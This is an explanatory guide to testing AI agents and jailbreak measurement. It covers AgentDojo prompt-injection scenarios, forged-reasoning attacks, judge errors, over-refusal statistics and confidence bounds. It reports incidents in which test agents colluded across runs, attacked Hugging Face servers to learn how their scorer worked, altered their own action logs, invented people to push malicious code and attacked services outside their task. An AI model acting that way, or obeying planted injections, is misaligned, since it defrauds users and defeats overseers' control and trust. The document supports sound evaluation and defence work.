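AgentDojo, the standard test environment for prompt injection, pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is ordinary work. The injection task is the attacker's goal, and it comes with a program that checks whether the attacker achieved it. A scenario of this kind might run as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, which is for £240.
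2. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the plumber's email. The tester has added a passage to it, written as if by the user, that asks for £900 to go to a different account.
3. The email reaches the model as a tool result, in the same stream of text as the user's request.
4. The agent chooses its next action. It can ignore the passage and pay the plumber, stop and ask the user, or transfer the £900.
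5. A program reads the simulated bank's records. If they show £900 going to the attacker's account, the attack succeeded.

The agent's final message doesn't affect this score. An agent might warn the user about a suspicious passage after obeying it, or report a payment that the bank had refused. Testers may also want to count attempted transfers separately, since an agent that failed only because the account was empty is still unsafe.

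A second check looks for the £240 payment to the plumber. The two results need separate scores because any combination is possible. If both payments go through, the user gets what they asked for and may not notice the theft for weeks. Suppose a team tests three agents on the same scenarios, with and without the planted text:

| Agent | Completes the task, no attack | Completes the task, under attack | Attack succeeds |
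|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, no special protection | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Capable, stops at anything suspicious | 85% | 15% | 1% |
| Weak | 25% | 20% | 2% |

The attack success rate alone doesn't reveal the weaknesses of the second and third agents, which score about equally well. An attacker can halt the second agent's work by planting any suspicious text. The third agent may resist attacks only because it isn't capable enough to make a transfer. With a better model, its attack success rate could rise even if nobody weakened its safeguards.

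### How well agents resist injection

In May 2025, Anthropic published results for agents that operate a computer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, reports that Claude Opus 4 prevented 71% of attacks without additional safeguards and 89% with them. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 prevented 74% and 88%, so the newer model was not clearly safer. Willison objected that even 99% would be a failing grade in application security. That standard is reasonable when an attacker can keep trying until something works, though it may be too strict when the attacker gets only one chance.

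In the large public competition of 2025, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once, so persistence matters. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of breaking an average model after about 20 tries. In practice, the chance of success varied widely because some contestants were experts and others were beginners, so 3% is a poor estimate of either group's success rate.

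In the latest AgentDojo results, AutoPI at its strongest succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B but in very few against Claude Haiku 5.5, which shows that current agents differ widely in how well they resist attack. A scenario counts as a success if at least one of many attempts worked, so these results aren't comparable with the contest's rate per attempt. The tests favoured the attacker, because AutoPI knew the user's task in advance and could watch what the agent did after each attempt, which few real attackers can do.

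AgentDojo's own fixed attacks have the opposite problem. Damianakis and Psounis report that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes in their taxonomy, while people attacking live defences rely much more on disguised text, imitation of the system's formatting and social engineering. A defence may also lower the attack success rate but leave many weaknesses in place. They cite tests by ASPIRE in which three defences removed only 7% to 19% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and the defence that reduced the success rate most did not remove the most vulnerabilities.

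### How models judge who is speaking

A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages, its own earlier reasoning and the results of its tools as one stream of text. Hidden tags mark where each part begins and ends, and training teaches the model to obey some parts and treat others only as information. Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on how text sounds when judging its source, sometimes more than on the tags, and named this role confusion.

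The first test used jailbreaks. Six OpenAI models from 2025 received 313 harmful requests, each with an added passage that imitated the model's own private reasoning and concluded that it should comply. The models had complied with the plain requests and with standard jailbreaks at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, success rates ranged from 17% to over 80%, depending on the model.

The researchers then had another model reword the forged passages, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording might have made the arguments less persuasive, but persuasiveness seems to have mattered little, because absurd arguments in the right style had worked almost as well as plausible ones.

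The fall from 61% to 10% applies to these jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. Ye and colleagues tested agents in separate experiments. In one, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. The plain instruction worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model, where it worked 26%. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time.

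The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity, using identical passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of tag so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled real users' messages as tool results and applied the probes to them. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user.

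This confusion also predicted whether ordinary injections would work. The researchers framed one fixed command in 212 ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. This correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than the rewording experiment, but it held after the researchers accounted for the claimed source of the text in each framing.

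Developers can train a model to distrust text that imitates its reasoning, but Ye and colleagues argue that the model would then also have to distrust its own reasoning, and that attackers would find new wordings. They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger and newer ones may be better at telling sources apart. Until someone shows that they are, testers can learn little about how a model handles other phrasings of an injection by trying only one. They can easily add versions that keep the command but change its style and claimed source.

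### When the test itself caused a break-in

AgentDojo's bank is simulated, so a mistaken transfer moves no real money. Tests of hacking ability are harder to contain because testers often give agents powerful tools and turn off the agents' safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared store of software packages that didn't separate its users' activity. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and eventually ran their own code there. About 95% of the agents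 involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' main motive appears to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the "flag", the data that serves as proof of a break-in. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find details of that check at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the flag alone would have earned a pass. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group. Some also experimented with altering the records of their own actions.

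METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that METR's staff had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Staff checked key passages themselves, but the number of messages is still more certain than the agents' motives.

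Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a smaller incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, all with open internet access. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

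AISI had allowed agents internet access to download tools, so the agent had not escaped from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where the prompt was correct, so fixing broken tasks would not have been enough to prevent this behavior.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and had resumed most of its work by October. OpenAI moved its training and testing environments offline and then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet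 and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Adversarial testing was evidently useful on the test environment too, but it would not have prevented AISI's incident, because testing a barrier doesn't reveal that someone has given an agent more access than it needs.

### A score that needs a footnote

Mistakes in a test's setup can also distort its results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

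A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network also had no active defenders, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. The result is still strong evidence that the two newer models can attack a well-secured network without human help when they start with that much access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed where the others succeeded. The error could still have made the range easier for all three, and only a repeat with the correct access would show by how much.

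A reader who saw only "12 out of 12" would have no reason to ask about any of this, so the flaw belongs next to the score, along with who had the extra access and whether anyone has repeated the test without it. The same applies to cheating, which AISI has found in all its tests of hacking ability. A program that checks only for a flag will count a cheat as a success unless someone reviews how the agent got the flag.

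### A checklist before the run

*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or built-in safeguards to contain a model. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also advises them to solve each task by the intended route, or confirm that somebody has, before giving it to an agent.

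| Part of the setup | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Start offline and allow only the connections the task needs. Give each run its own package store, files and memory. Attack the barriers before relying on them. | A shared package store let OpenAI's agents communicate. |
| Credentials | Use fake accounts where possible. Otherwise issue short-lived credentials with minimal permissions, and cancel them after each run. | GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind, according to CyberScoop. |
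| Logging | Record every tool call and network request somewhere the agent can't reach. Save the prompt, the starting access and the safeguard settings. | An agent may alter records it can reach, and an unrecorded setup error can't be disclosed. |
| Live monitoring | Watch actions as they happen, and automatically block any that leave the permitted scope. | The activity at AISI began on 25 July, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. |
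| Stopping a run | Decide in advance what will trigger a stop and who can order it. Rehearse cutting off the network, ending every run and warning outsiders. | Once alerted, AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. |

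## Scoring outputs and computing a success rate

An attack success rate depends on the number of tries, the judge and the choice of requests. Each can move the rate by tens of percentage points without any change in the system's safety.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two success rates. They treat a success rate as an estimate of some quantity in a wider population, like the survival rate in a medical trial. They set two conditions, and a comparison can easily meet one without meeting the other. First, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Second, the measurement must be valid, meaning that each rate reflects the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

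### One try against 392

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who proposed a jailbreak that changes only the sampling settings. For each request, they tried 49 combinations of settings and took eight replies from each, or 392 replies. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, this method scored 0.89. The paper compared it with GCG, the gradient search that adds a string of tokens to a request, but took only one reply per request using GCG's final string. GCG scored 0.31, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

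Suppose each reply has a chance $p$ of being a success. It fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ independent replies all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

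A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the scores of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which method is better. GCG might still be the weaker of the two. A fairer test would have judged replies to 392 of the 500 strings that GCG goes through for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of sampling settings by taking 49 replies per request at every setting. The average single-try success rate stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and 49 tries are often enough to get a success even when the chance on each try is small.

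Testers can't calculate a many-try success rate from an average single-try rate alone. Two models could both average 20% on a single try. If one always answers a fifth of the requests and never answers the rest, its rate after 49 tries is still 20%. If the other has a 20% chance of answering any request on each try, its rate after 49 tries is almost 100%. To convert between numbers of tries, testers need to keep the results for each request.

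Repeating a plain request, which worked well in the tests by Angell and colleagues, may even rival elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at temperature 2, without a jailbreak. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

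### When the judge makes mistakes

Two rates can use the same number of tries and still mislead if the judge is wrong too often. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes then add $\text{TPR}\times\alpha$ to the score and real failures add $\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$, so on average

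$$\text{score} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
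| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks clearly less safe, but only because the judge is more lenient with attackers when it reads B's replies. A tester who knows the error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$ for A and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$ for B. The correction becomes unreliable when the two error rates are close together, because the small denominator magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates.

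Success rates can differ so much between judges that the ranking of two models reverses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of one jailbreak on two older Claude models. The success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, likewise concludes that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

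Using one judge throughout helps only if its error rates stay the same. The measured gap between two systems is then the true gap multiplied by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, so it is too small but has the right sign. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that uses a single automated evaluator to score replies to plain prompts and to jailbreaks. The average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. However, jailbroken replies often look unusual, and if the judge scores them less accurately than ordinary replies, the measured fall could be too large or too small.

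### Checking a judge against people

Testers can estimate a judge's error rates by having people label a sample of the same replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier was trained for this job, and the other three are small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, is the success rate that each judge would report:

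| Judge | Share of its "successes" that were real | Share of real successes it found | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

According to the human labels, the correct answer was about 45%. Gao didn't tune the prompt for the three general models, and larger models would probably do better. The classifier also had an advantage, since its developers built this set of replies to validate it.

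Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "successes" that were real. This works for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%, but barely changes the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, which mainly errs by missing real successes. To correct for missed successes, a tester must also divide by the judge's true-positive rate. Precision also depends on how common real successes are, so a figure from one set of replies may be wrong for another.

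In FAR.AI's study of jailbreaks built from combined techniques, Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much it contained from a prepared list of harmful details. A reply counted as a success only if it passed a threshold on all three scores. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of these, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

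The judge's verdicts differed from the first labels on 84 replies. Reviewers labelled these again without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 18. The review lowered the judge's false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% (8 of 354) and the share of real jailbreaks it missed from 28.5% to 23.6% (58 of 246). Because the reviewers looked only at disagreements, the process could improve the judge's figures but not worsen them. It also left uncorrected any mistakes that the judge and the first labeller shared.

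A miss rate of 23.6% means a true-positive rate of 76.4%. If this judge reports a 50% success rate, the corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.50-0.023}{0.764-0.023} \approx 0.64$$

The true rate would be about 64%, so the judge makes the system look safer than it is.

This correction depends on how FAR.AI chose the sample. Two thirds of the replies came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers picked them so that the judge had marked about half as successes. People found that 58 of the 206 replies the judge rejected in this group, or 28%, were real jailbreaks. A test with an observed rate of 50% has a similar mix, so 64% is a reasonable estimate. At an observed rate of 10%, the formula would barely change the figure, but if 28% of the rejected replies were again missed jailbreaks, the true rate would be about 35%. The true rate would be closer to 10% if the rejected replies are flat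 refusals, which are easy to judge, and closer to 35% if they are hedged half-answers, which aren't. The other 200 replies came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and contained no real jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

The judge also missed more of the real jailbreaks in biology (33%) than in cyber (11%). A biology jailbreak that worked every time would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% that FAR.AI required to call it universal. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's variants passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. The judge probably recognises thorough answers more easily than average ones.

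### How many tries multiply false alarms

The formula for repeated tries also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 replies is $1-0.977^{100}$, or about 90%. A model that never gave a harmful answer could have a measured attack success rate of about 90%. In practice the errors aren't independent, and a judge will rarely flag a plain refusal, so the effect is usually smaller.

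Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this effect in tests of five attacks on four open models. They collected 6,642 human labels and concluded that attacks such as Best-of-N, which can send up to 10,000 variations of a request, owed much of their apparent success to the judge's false positives. They also found that judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average, though on replies that were unusually hard to judge. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals, and judges usually get those right.

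Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, so that a single false alarm is less likely to determine the result. When a test produces only a few successes, people can read all of them.

### Harmless requests in a harmful test set

A test with the wrong requests gives a misleading success rate even if the judge makes no mistakes. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues used for their repetition test were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how the subscription model of adult websites works. Answering either would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would be a clear violation, seven would be borderline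 and two would be plainly acceptable.

If a share $m$ of the requests is harmless and the model answers all of those, its measured success rate is

$$m + (1-m)\,\alpha$$

If $m$ is 30% and the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be 31%. In the study that produced the 160 requests, models answered 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and up to 94% in some categories. Some of the 83% success rate for plain repetition must also come from requests that the model had no reason to refuse.

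Removing bad requests from a test set takes expertise. FAR.AI had two specialists review each of its 180 technical requests, partly to check whether someone could make the request sound innocent without changing its substance. The specialists disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about other subjects, because dangerous knowledge in those fields overlaps with ordinary industrial work.

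### Measuring over-refusal

Harmless requests in a harmful test set also reward needless refusal. A model that refuses to discuss dating apps gets a better safety score than one that answers. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate refusal with safety, and that researchers increasingly question this.

Testers can guard against it by reporting the over-refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. Suppose an update changes the two rates as follows:

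| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 4% |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 15% |

If one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of every million requests the new version prevents 60 harmful answers and blocks about 120,000 more legitimate requests. A single combined score would hide this tradeoff, which may be worth making if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon but not if they are rude jokes.

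The legitimate requests should be close in subject to the harmful ones, because nearly every model will answer a plainly harmless request. A test of biology safeguards might include questions from vaccine researchers, for example. Testers also need a rule for partial answers, and for products such as Claude Fable 5 that pass some requests to an older model. These passed-on requests should be counted separately, because the user gets an answer, but perhaps a worse one. The two rates can reasonably use different numbers of tries. An attacker may try a hundred times, but an ordinary user will often give up after one refusal, so it is sensible to measure over-refusal on a single try. Judges make mistakes here as well, and the same correction works with "refused" in place of "succeeded".

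### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Even human labels depend on what the labellers were asked to look for. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its code wouldn't run. FAR.AI required specific, usable guidance but didn't check whether it was correct. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a human label of "partially successful" as a success. A reply can meet any of these criteria without giving an attacker an answer that works.

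Checking this directly is difficult, since few people can tell a good weapon recipe from a bad one and nobody should test it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round the problem. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is the accuracy of the answers it gives when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

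$$\frac{B-J}{B}$$

Llama 3.1 70B originally got 94% of school maths problems right. When jailbroken with PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost about 91% of that accuracy and got about 8% right. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and there was no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the loss of accuracy. An attack that gets an answer 90% of the time but reduces accuracy as much as PAIR would yield a correct answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 19% for an attack that gets an answer 20% of the time with no loss of accuracy. Ranking these two attacks by success rate would put the less useful one first.

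Nikolić and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and concluded that more capable models don't lose less. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came to the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Most of the loss for Opus came from one set, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four sets, its average loss was 3.5%.

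The two studies tested different kinds of attack, which may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into some kind of code, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. The 2025 study found the largest performance losses with attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt, and the 2026 study didn't include any of those. Such attacks might still substantially reduce a frontier model's performance. But an attacker can choose the method that reduces performance least, and the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tried reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%.

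Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. In a preliminary test, they ran a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent on longer biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to agents, so a determined attacker could probably reduce that loss. They advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax in a safety case unless they have measured it for the particular model, attack and task.

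## What a test that finds no failure shows

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would take a similar shortcut. It gave the models very hard problems from the same hacking benchmark and planted weaknesses in nearby services they had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off and its reasoning effort at the maximum, attacked those services in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked them.

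The same document includes a different result from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had tested for only one kind of shortcut. OpenAI warns that finding no cases in its test is limited evidence about other tasks.

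A test may find no failures because the system is sound. It may also find none because failures are too rare to appear in the sample, the attacks are too weak or aimed at the wrong place, the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or the judge overlooked failures that did occur.

A test that finds no failure is easier to believe when it catches another system failing. OpenAI's test caught GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5, though it found nothing against Claude Fable 5 or Sol. If no model had failed, the test itself might have been faulty. Still, attacks that work on a weak system may not work on a strong one, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks had done well on static tests. A developer may also have trained its model on the attacks in the test. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak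 tests from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

Later events can also undermine a good result. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### The rule of three

Suppose each try has the same unknown chance $p$ of exposing a failure, and the tries are independent. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance that all $n$ tries come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

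$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ tries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely a failure seemed before the test.

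FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 attack variants, so the 95% upper bound on the share that work is 0.3%. In a space of 100 million variants, Claude Fable 5 could have had 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and the search would still have had a 5% chance of missing them all. An attacker needs only one, and if the space contained only one, a tester would have to try 95 million variants to have a 95% chance of finding it.

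The bound is much looser for any one kind of attack. The search spread its variants evenly over 23 core strategies, so each had about 43, which gives a bound of about 7% per strategy.

These figures depend on three assumptions:

- **The tester samples at random from the stated pool.** The 0.3% applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. The expert's 500 variants also found nothing against Claude Fable 5, but they don't tighten the bound for the whole space, because the expert chose them by hand.
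- **The judge misses nothing.** If a judge catches a share $t$ of real failures, the bound rises to $3/(nt)$. At the 76.4% that FAR.AI measured, 0.3% would become 0.4% if each variant depended on a single reply. In fact a variant had to pass a threshold over dozens of replies, so the judge's misses could hide far more than that, especially in biology.
- **The attacker doesn't search cleverly.** The bound is the chance that a blind draw succeeds. A tiny share of working variants offers little protection from someone who knows where to look, as FAR.AI's expert did with Grok 4.5.

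### Rare failures in a busy product

When the UK AI Security Institute told Astra more explicitly to stay off the internet, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. If the true rate is 0.4%, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attacks, and might have reported that the instruction solved the problem.

A test of 10,000 requests would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time, but a product that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million requests without a failure, and people would have to check any false alarms.

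Multiplying the failure rate from a test by the number of requests in real use gives a sound estimate of failures only if the test requests resemble the real ones. A failure that occurs once in a million hacking requests will be much less common in a product that people mostly use for email.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak nobody found

Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to turn a lack of jailbreaks into a minimum cost. They imagine an attacker who draws variants at random and screens each on 8 requests, as FAR.AI's own search did. The attacker then tests each survivor on about 100 requests and stops at the first one that works on at least 75%. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

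$$\text{cost} = c \times k \times \frac{V}{W} \times r$$

$c$ is the price of one attempt, $k$ is the average number of attempts per variant, $V$ is the number of variants in the test, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successful variants are near-copies of one another. If 10 variants in 1,000 would pass, the attacker has to try about 100 to find one.

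When no variant works, $W$ is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore set $W$ to 3, because a search that finds three successes on average will find none about 5% of the time ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). With 1,000 variants, the attacker then has to work through about 333, which gives a lower bound of about $14,200.

The $14,200 bound partly measures the tester's effort. If FAR.AI tested twice as many variants and again found nothing, the bound would roughly double without any change in the model. The bound is also the same for every model and area where the search failed. It hardly changes if the attacker skips the first step, although skipping that step raises the typical estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $393 to about $3,300. The bound is best read as the limit of what this search could measure, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder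 to break.

The figure is a lower bound on an attacker's average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. In a random search, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before spending a tenth of the average cost. The estimate also assumes that the attacker draws at random from FAR.AI's pool, so someone with a better method could pay less.

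### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Counting failures throws away information, because a refusal that the model nearly didn't give counts the same as one it was certain to give. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. The method has four steps:

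1. Take a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
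4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, would exceed.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is one half:

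| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that the worst prompt among 100,000 will produce a harmful answer one time in ten.

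Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

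Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method will probably fail when the prompts in use differ from those in the sample. A sample of prose requests would not reveal failures on requests written in verse, and an attacker who adapts to refusals will soon write prompts unlike any in the sample. The line also depends on only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million a day is an increase of five. They suggest running the calculation on live traffic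 after release, which would keep the sample closer to what users send.

### How researchers measure recognition

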